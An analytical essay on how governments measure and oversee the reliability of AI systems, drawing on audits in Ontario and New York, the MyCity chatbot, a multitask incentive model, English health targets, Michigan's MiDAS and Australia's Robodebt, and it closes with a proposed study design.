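The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that systems from all 20 suppliers that won approval had made mistakes. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

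Supply Ontario approved the suppliers anyway, because accuracy, a useful measure of reliability, counted for 20 of the 530 points available, or less than 4%. A presence in Ontario was worth 159. Suppliers needed 371 points in total, but there was no minimum for accuracy, so a system could score zero for the accuracy of its notes and still pass. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

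The test used only two recordings, too few to estimate how often a system errs in real appointments, and had no notes written by doctors for comparison. Suppliers produced their notes offline, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, although they had to declare that they had not edited it. Doctors are supposed to review the notes, but the systems did not require them to confirm that they had. Estimates of minutes saved can leave out the time this review takes.

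### What auditors asked for and did not get

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined four state agencies' use of AI between January 2019 and November 2024. The agencies used it for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls, catching fraudulent driving licence applications and assisting older people. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, the auditors found that none of the four had periodically reviewed whether their AI was reliable, accurate and free of bias. The state had no inventory of its AI, and its eight-page AI policy had two sentences on managing bias.

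The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined that the state's AI policy applied to it. The corrections department's contract for monitoring phone calls did not address bias that might lead to unfair investigations of prisoners. These are serious gaps in procedure, but the auditors did not report how many drivers the facial recognition wrongly flagged or how many calls the software misinterpreted, because the agencies had not collected the reviews that would contain those figures.

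A 2023 audit made three recommendations on New York City's governance of AI, and in August 2026 the comptroller's auditors judged all three only partially implemented. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance and started assessing risks, but agencies took part in those assessments voluntarily and reported their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city had yet to complete its monitoring of accuracy and bias, among other activities, Smart Cities Dive reports.

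Auditors elsewhere have found similar gaps. In October 2026 Virginia's state watchdog criticised unclear rules and a lack of guidance on assessing AI risks, according to *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026). According to IDM, the Audit Office of New South Wales examined AI use at ten agencies for *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) and found that all ten kept a register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed.

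Ontario's auditors looked most closely at what the government measures. They found that the province's AI strategy for its public service had no measurable outcomes, metrics or targets. They also asked for evidence that the facial recognition behind a new identity check worked for everyone. The ministry had a supplier's report on 214 people, which described the group as "too small", and a second report covering only two age groups. It had not challenged either report and had no plan at the time to monitor bias after launch. The ministry has since said that it adopted testing with diverse users and offers other ways to prove identity, but the auditors have not verified this.

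Some of the audit's recommendations would add new measures. The auditors asked Supply Ontario to set minimum scores for accuracy, bias and security in future purchases, and the ministry to set targets for the use of Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website approved for staff. These targets would measure adoption, but they have a safety purpose because Copilot accounted for only 6% of employees' use of such sites between April and August 2025, and the others lacked its data protection. The ministry now counts about 23,000 monthly Copilot users, but the number of people still using the other sites would be a better measure of whether the risk has fallen.

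### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched an AI chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it gave illegal advice. It told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

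The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas" (Fortune, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024) and promised improvements. Within days the city posted a more prominent warning that the chatbot was a beta product and that people should not treat its answers as legal advice (The Markup, 2024). The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025, a year after the reporters' tests, it extended the chatbot to government services in general.

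Unlike most of the governments described so far, New York City measured this system's reliability. Its technology office produced a weekly accuracy report and told auditors that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. In the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the city comptroller, whose office is separate from the state comptroller's, disputed these figures.

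| Measure | Technology office | City auditors | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 | The office divided by the prompts recorded, the auditors by the questions asked |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71% | The office divided by all responses, the auditors by the 70 that users rated |
| Inconsistent answers | None recorded in August 2025 | Found in the auditors' own tests | The auditors asked the same question twice |

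Both feedback figures are misleading. They appear to come from the same 50 negative ratings in July and August 2025, when people asked more than 2,200 questions. The technology office's figure treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, while the auditors' figure gives great weight to the few who left one, and annoyed users are more likely to do so. The accuracy figures are more informative, but the auditors' recalculation still relies on the office's judgement of which answers were right. It also ignores how serious the mistakes were, so an answer that sends someone to the wrong web page counts the same as one that tells an employer to keep workers' tips.

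User ratings were particularly unlikely to reveal the illegal advice, because a restaurant owner who asks about tips may like the answer, and the employees who lose the money never see the chatbot.

In their own tests, the auditors asked the chatbot whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from the property line. It first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. A small change in word order, or typing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the result, which may disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English. To document its testing before and after launch, the technology office produced a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which was too brief for the auditors to tell whether the test had covered inaccurate answers. The auditors recommended structured attempts to make the chatbot fail, and the office replied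 that it already did this.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced in January 2026 that the city would shut the chatbot down, and it was offline by 4 February. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. It had stayed online for about 22 months after the reporters published their findings. The city's accuracy figures did not prompt the decision, and would have supported keeping the chatbot.

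### What each kind of check can reach

The MyCity chatbot was unusually easy for outsiders to test because anyone could type in a question. Reporters cannot do the same with software that scores tax returns or monitors prisoners' calls. Mistakes in those systems usually become public only when the people affected complain, sue or appear in an analysis such as California's study of paused unemployment claims. News reports are therefore a poor guide to which systems fail most.

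Auditors can demand access to systems hidden from the public, but their audits usually come late. The state comptroller's 2023 audit of New York City covered the period up to November 2022, almost a year before the chatbot launched, and the city comptroller's report came 21 months after the reporters' tests. Auditors also tend to ask for policies, inventories and risk assessments, which every agency should have and are easy to compare. Testing a system's outputs requires more knowledge of its subject.

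Pilots come earliest, when it is easiest to change course. But they last weeks or months, so they seldom show how a system performs after its rules or users change. Volunteers are also likely to be keener and more careful than colleagues who receive the tool later. In the four state pilots, the users were government employees who could recognise some mistakes that a person asking a public chatbot about benefits would often miss.

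New York City could cover some of what these checks miss. In 2025 the city council passed laws requiring an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of agencies' algorithms and create a process for public complaints, which would let people report errors by systems that reporters cannot test. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said in August that the budget included six positions for the office, but Route Fifty reported that City Hall had announced nothing further about its work.

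## Whether rewarding adoption makes governments less careful

Many governments reward the use of AI in some way, as Abu Dhabi does with its target of full automation, but very few track how often their AI is wrong. Such rewards may also make officials less careful.

The claim is that officials who are rewarded for deploying AI but not for checking it will check it less than they would have without the reward, so the error rate rises. The reward can be a bonus, good publicity, a place in a ranking, a bigger budget or a safer job. A rise in the number of errors does not prove that officials are less careful, because errors increase with use even when the error rate stays the same.

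### Two tasks and one official

The standard explanation of how this could happen comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies an employer who wants an employee to do several things but can measure only some of them. Paying for a measured task can raise total effort, but it also shifts effort between tasks. For example, a school that pays teachers by test results may get more teaching of basic skills and less attention to curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests miss.

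A simplified version of their model fits an official who has to deploy AI and check it. Let a be the effort that goes into deployment and c the effort that goes into checking. The government gives a reward r for each unit of a, because it can count deployments. It gives nothing for c, which it does not measure, but the official wants to get things right, and m is the strength of that private concern. The two efforts together cost the official

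½(a² + c²) + g·a·c

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The number g, between −1 and 1, describes how deployment and checking affect each other. Work on one makes the other harder if g is positive and easier if g is negative.

The official chooses a and c to make r·a + m·c minus this cost as large as possible. At the best choice, the gain from slightly more of either effort equals its extra cost:

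r = a + g·c

m = c + g·a

Solving the two equations gives

a = (r − g·m) / (1 − g²)

c = (m − g·r) / (1 − g²)

A higher reward for deployment therefore reduces checking if g is positive, increases it if g is negative, and has no effect on it if g is zero. In the table, m is 1 and r rises from 1 to 1.5.

| g | Reward r | Deployment a | Checking c | Checking per unit of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
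| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 0.88 |

When deployment and checking compete, raising the reward for deployment by half doubles deployment and halves checking. Checking stops altogether at a reward of 2. When the two tasks help each other, raising the reward by half increases both.

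The last column falls in all three cases, and would for any value of g between −1 and 1. Even an official who checks more because of the reward spreads that checking over more deployments. This matters where checking has to grow with use, as when staff sample a chatbot's answers, but less where one good test covers a system for all its users.

The claim therefore depends on g, which depends on how an agency organises the work. It is probably positive in an office where the same few people launch and test systems under a deadline, and most state AI officers report having too few staff. It could be negative where a launch makes the next check easier, for example by leaving behind test questions, a log of answers or a caseworker who has learned how the software fails. Nobody appears to have estimated g for a government agency.

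Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward should be. If the government can measure deployment exactly and checking not at all, their formula becomes, in this model,

best r = B₁ − g·B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the public of a unit of deployment, and B₂ is the value of a unit of checking beyond the satisfaction it gives the official. Suppose B₁ is 1.5 and B₂ is 1. If g is 0.5, the best reward is 1, so a reward of 1.5 would be too high. If g is −0.5, the best reward is 2, which is more than deployment is worth on its own, because rewarding deployment also leads to some checking.

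In an extreme version of the model, the two tasks draw on the official's attention in exactly the same way, so any reward for the measured task pulls all the attention away from the other. If the neglected task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the measure of the rewarded task is perfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why home repair contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Delays are common and easy to measure, but the homeowner cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail.

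Their evidence for the theory comes from the contracts firms write. For example, electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents where each person's sales were hard to measure. This fits the model, but it doesn't show how much less careful employees become when offered a reward. English hospitals and ambulance services provide better evidence on that.

### Waiting times in the English health service

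From 2001 the British government gave each public health care organisation in England a yearly star rating, based on a few key targets and a larger set of other indicators. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked public shaming and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, so Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, could compare England with its neighbours and with its own past.

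The reported gains were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. A government that sets agencies a numerical target for doing more of something, and threatens penalties for missing it, will probably get more of it.

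Some of the improvement was false. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Normally the number of calls would decline fairly smoothly with each extra minute of response time. Some services instead recorded a spike just under eight minutes and very few calls just over it, which strongly implies that staff had rewritten times between eight and nine minutes. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts. Trusts could also interpret "life-threatening" differently, and the share of calls they classed that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

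To meet their four-hour target, some emergency departments also kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them in time, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Officially, 96% of patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but in a survey of patients the figure was 77%.

The most serious harm occurred in a part of the service that no target covered. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and that is probably an underestimate. Follow-up appointments correspond to c in the model. They took the same doctors' time as the measured task, so g was positive and c fell.

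Bevan and Hood could not determine how much of the overall gain remained after such losses, because nobody systematically audited hospitals' self-reported figures. They call this the "audit hole" and point out that a government pleased with its results has little reason to fill it. The studies they cite found manipulation in 7% to 33% of the organisations examined. Most organisations may therefore have been honest, but a minister could not have identified them from the reported figures alone.

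The simple model treats the official's private concern m as fixed, but Bevan and Hood raise the possibility that a target can change people's motives. They distinguish three groups: people who volunteer their own failures, people who are honest but keep quiet, and people who share the government's goals but will manipulate a target if they have a reason. A target can move people from the first two groups into the third, because those who stay honest see others rewarded for manipulated numbers. In the model, that shift is a fall in m. With g at 0.5 and r at 1.5, a fall in m from 1 to 0.8 cuts checking from 0.33 to 0.07. With g at −0.5, a fall in m to 0.7 would cancel the rise in checking that the higher reward produced.

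No state or province described so far threatens to dismiss managers for deploying too few AI systems, so the pressure to cheat is weaker than it was in English hospitals. But a shorter wait benefits patients directly, while a deployed chatbot is at best a means to a benefit. An agency could meet a deployment target, without falsifying anything, by counting one project as three or launching a tool that nobody needs.

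### Michigan's fraud findings

Two governments automated welfare decisions under pressure to save or recover money, and both wrongly accused many people. Neither had adoption targets, so these cases bear on adoption rewards only by analogy. The software also followed rules that people had written and did not learn from data. The cases still show how officials responded to warnings about an automated system that was delivering the result they wanted.

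Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeal ruling, the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible by itself. MiDAS used logic trees, which are chains of yes-or-no rules, and found fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. A federal district court held that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. Some of them therefore had little reason to treat the questionnaire as urgent.

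The number of fraud cases nearly doubled within two years to almost 27,000, and the penalties came to nearly $57 million, Metro Times reported. One person's fines exceeded $100,000. In a first review, officials overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 findings they reviewed, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results of a larger review, which covered cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the person had not appealed.

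| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both together | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The software could therefore correctly identify an overpayment but wrongly label it fraud, which brought the penalties. A much smaller share of cases was reversed when an investigator was involved, but the agency may have sent investigators a different mix of cases, and the 44% error rate with human review was still high.

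The state gained from the findings because penalties and interest went into a special account. The account's balance rose from $3.1 million in the 2010–11 budget year to $160.1 million in 2017–18, according to *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), an analysis for the Michigan House of Representatives. In 2015 the legislature allowed the state to spend the account on job training as well as on running the agency, and it later moved $10 million from the account to the general budget. Employers' penalties for late contributions go into the same account, and Gielczyk states that the share that came from wrongly accused people is unknown.

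The dates only partly support the idea that Michigan kept accusing people of fraud because the accusations brought in money. The agency developed the system from 2011 and launched it in 2013, but the wider uses of the money came in 2015, the same year it switched off automatic fraud findings. Revenue was also rising before the launch, from $13.1 million in 2009–10 to $26.7 million in 2012–13, and it peaked at $61 million in 2015–16. Bridge Michigan cites experts who say the system started with the aim of saving the state money, and *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) lists more revenue among the system's purposes. Neither source includes a figure that officials had to reach.

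How the agency treated warnings is better evidence for the claim. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell which of two directors had received it. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make a finding of fraud. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, replied that the regulations allowed it, although she had already switched the feature off after staff told her that it found fraud too often. On the other side, the head of the computer project testified that he and Geskey had looked into whether the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud and found that it did not.

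In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr and to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). In the federal case, the appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors in 2023 because they had not violated clearly established law. An official who neglects to check an automated system may thus face no personal consequence, which leaves m as the main reason to check.

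During the pandemic the same agency came under the opposite pressure. As claims surged in 2020, it removed fraud controls from MiDAS to pay people faster, as Bridge Michigan reported from an audit. In 2013, when it wanted to catch fraud, it had dropped safeguards for claimants. Both times it gave up protections that nobody was pressing it to keep. Still, paying quickly in an emergency may well have been the right choice, even if it let some fraud through.

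### Robodebt and its savings

Australia's 2015–16 budget included a package of welfare measures that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching people's incomes against their benefits, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

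Australia's Robodebt scheme relied heavily on income averaging. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits while earning nothing for the other half. These figures are invented, but many casual workers have years like this. Spread evenly over 26 fortnights, the annual income of A$26,000 looks like A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which the person had no work and correctly reported no income. The calculation then shows a debt that doesn't exist. Averaging works only for people whose income hardly changes, and many people claim benefits because their income has changed.

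The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Bill Shorten, a critic of the government that ran the scheme and later the responsible minister, put the total at A$1.76 billion in debts unlawfully raised against some 526,000 people, which is about A$3,350 each.

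A royal commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, reported in July 2023. In a passage that APRA quotes, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that the scheme was rushed, that officials took little interest in whether it was legal, and that they went to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". She also found that the institutions meant to check the department had been ineffective. The case comes close to the mechanism in the model, since ministers rewarded savings while the law and the effect on claimants got too little attention.

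The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, which deal with both the reward and the checks. Two would require departments to document the assumptions behind the savings they promise and give that documentation to the finance department. The finance department could then test the savings figures, so a department could no longer win approval with a figure that nobody had examined. Others would require budget proposals to state whether they need a change in the law, give people a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. The commission also suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for their technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. The recommendations do not include requiring departments to publish how many of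 their automated decisions turn out to be wrong.

After the inquiry, Australia's anti-corruption commission examined whether people referred to it had acted corruptly in particular episodes, including the process that led the cabinet to approve the scheme as a budget measure (NACC 2026). If some officials knew that the scheme was unlawful and concealed this, then saying that a reward shifted their attention understates what they did.

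Another reading of both cases is that Michigan and Australia went wrong because they set out to find cheats. Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, argues that government algorithms start from a "fraud-first presumption" that governments should abandon. If that presumption caused the failures, no amount of checking based on it would have prevented them, and an adoption target for a translation tool would carry little of the same danger.

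The two scandals also do not show how often automation under financial pressure goes wrong, because both became famous for failing. A department that automated its debt collection under a savings target and calculated the debts correctly would not have faced a royal commission.

### Targets for the use of AI

Direct cases, in which a government rewarded AI use itself, are recent. The clearest example of a rush is in China, where local governments hurried to install DeepSeek's powerful, freely available model after the company released it in January 2025. In February 2025, the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 AI "digital employees" for office work and public services. The district reported that they corrected the format of official documents with more than 95% accuracy and cut the time for reviewing them by 90%. The accuracy figure is a measure of reliability, which is more than most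 governments publish, but it covers only formatting and doesn't show whether the content is correct, such as the reason a letter gives for refusing a permit.

No published national quota required districts to do this, but local officials in China compete for promotion, and their superiors can easily notice an early launch of a celebrated domestic technology. The effect may therefore have been much like that of a target.

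In October 2025 two central government bodies, the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued guidelines on large AI models in government work. Under the guidelines, models should play a supporting role and agencies should guard against hallucinations. Cities should follow their province's overall requirements, and counties should in principle reuse computing power and models from higher levels of government instead of building their own. This last rule limits what local officials can compete on. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue more generally that an employer who cannot measure quality can restrict activities that compete for a worker's attention instead of changing the worker's pay.

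The guidelines suggest that officials in Beijing thought some of the local deployment was hasty or wasteful. They contain no count of errors, so they do not establish that it was less accurate than slower deployment would have been. Two months earlier, the central government had set its AI Plus targets for the use of AI devices and agents, so local officials had numerical targets for adoption but only a written warning about mistakes.

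In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the trade-off explicit in an AI strategy that told the military to treat slowness as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. A month may be enough to test a model that drafts emails, but it is very little time to test one that helps choose targets. The strategy may be right about the danger of falling behind a rival, but it tells officials to favour speed over care instead of letting them weigh the two.

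In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told civil servants that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI can do better, faster and to the same standard. Taken literally, this rewards adoption only after someone has compared the quality of the tool's work with a person's. Civil servants with a deadline and no measure of quality may skip the comparison.

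Adoption targets can also improve safety. Ontario's auditors wanted one for the province's approved chatbot, and each employee who switched to it from a less secure chatbot would have made the government's data safer. Here deployment and care went together, and g was negative.

### The case for pushing adoption

Supporters of adoption targets can cite the model. An official for whom g is positive and who cares about checking will deploy no AI unless the reward is large enough. With no reward, that official would be very careful but would deploy nothing. With g at 0.5 and m at 1, deployment is zero until r passes 0.5.

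Code for America put about half the US states in its lowest grade for everyday use of AI, and few of Colorado's eligible employees had taken up the approved tool. Most state governments are therefore far from the careless rush that critics of adoption targets fear. Low use could reflect a sound judgement that the tools are not ready, but it could equally reflect habit, a lack of training or fear of blame.

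Not using AI can also cause harm, which is at least as hard to see as AI's mistakes. A claimant who waits three months for a decision because an office is short of staff doesn't appear in any incident log. People also make errors. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had stopped making automatic fraud findings, judges reversed or changed the unemployment agency's decision in 41% of the cases that reached them. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so these cases are not a random sample. Still, judging an AI system fairly requires comparing its errors with those of the staff it would replace or assist.

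The OECD adds that missing data on impact makes officials more averse to risk. An official who cannot show a sceptical minister or auditor that a tool works is safer not launching it. If so, the lack of measurement holds back good systems as well as protecting bad ones. This effect would also push g below zero, because each well-documented check would make the next launch easier to defend.

These arguments support rewarding adoption, but they don't support rewarding it alone. Suppose the government can measure checking after all and gives a reward s for each unit of it. The formula becomes

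c = (m + s − g·r) / (1 − g²)

With g at 0.5 and r at 1.5, a reward for checking (s) of 0.25 raises checking from 0.33 back to its earlier level of 0.67. Deployment falls from 1.33 to 1.17, which is still 75% more than before the government raised the reward for adoption. A state could keep most of the gain in use without becoming less careful. In practice, s might mean publishing an error rate with every usage figure, or counting a system towards the adoption target only after someone has tested it.

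An agency could also manipulate a target for checking by testing its easiest cases, or by marking its own answers generously, as New York City's technology office may have done with its chatbot. Bevan and Hood suggest making the timing and method of measurement unpredictable, auditing the data, and sending inspectors in person, since staff often tell visitors what the figures leave out. For an AI system, an outside reviewer could draw a random sample of answers on a date the agency does not know.

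Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that it is best to give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A strong incentive for the first person then doesn't draw effort away from the other tasks. A government could set ambitious targets for the team that launches AI systems and leave the checking to a separate office with a fixed budget and no stake in meeting those targets. Tamil Nadu's e-Governance Agency instead both builds systems and helps to score them.

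### How to test the claim

States and provinces adopt their targets at different dates, which makes a study possible. Researchers would compare the change in a state after it sets an adoption target with the change over the same years in similar states that have not set one:

effect = (error rate after − error rate before, in states with a target) − (the same difference in states without one)

The second difference removes changes that affected both groups, such as better models. In an invented example, reviewers find errors in 6% of AI-assisted decisions in both groups at the start, and later find 9% in the states with a target and 7% in the others. The estimated effect of the target is then an increase of two percentage points. An estimate of zero or below would count against the claim. Bevan and Hood's comparison of England with the rest of the United Kingdom has the same basic structure.

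The study would need states with AI adoption targets for agencies that make decisions about people, not just goals for startups or private firms' use of AI. Few US states have published a numerical target for government use of AI, so researchers would probably have to include Indian states, Gulf emirates or Chinese provinces, whose laws and services differ a great deal.

The timing of targets is a further problem, because states do not set them at random. An enthusiastic governor may announce an adoption target, hire a chief AI officer and order risk assessments in the same month, and the study would then measure their combined effect. The states that move first may also be those where AI use was already growing fastest. Researchers could check whether trends already differed in the years before the target, and could compare each state only with those that had not yet set one, since a state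 already under a target is a poor guide to what would happen without one. The strongest design would be for a state to introduce the target in randomly chosen agencies first.

The largest obstacle to testing for this effect is measuring the outcome. States that do not measure safety have no error rates to compare, and the effect may be greatest in those states. A study that used published figures would include only the governments careful enough to publish them, which would hide the effect. Incident logs would be worse, because they depend on a state's reporting rules as much as on its failures.

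Researchers could get round this by using case files instead of the agencies' own counts. Agencies generally keep records of benefit decisions, fraud flags and appeals, even if no one has totalled the mistakes. Independent reviewers could draw a random sample from before and after each target, remove the names and dates, and judge each decision against the rules. They should do the same for decisions that staff made without AI, to see whether the whole office had become less careful.

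The work would be considerable but manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point effect in the invented example, at the usual standard of statistical significance, reviewers would need roughly 5,100 files for each of the four error rates, or about 20,400 in total. At ten minutes a file, that is 3,400 hours, around two years' work for one person. They would actually need more files than this because decisions from the same state resemble one another, and adding states would help more than adding files. The researchers would also need permission to read confidential records, which an audit office already has and a university usually does not.

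Error rates alone would not show whether a lack of care caused the errors, so the study should also record effort directly. It could count the hours staff spent on testing before each launch and note whether the risk assessment came before or after the launch date. If an adoption target raised the error rate while testing hours held steady, the cause would be something other than less care, perhaps harder cases or weaker software. These records are patchy, and some agencies would have to start keeping them before the target took effect, but the case files already exist. Michigan's officials reviewed 62,784 fraud findings within about two years of switching off the automatic system, but only after outsiders had pressed them for the figures.
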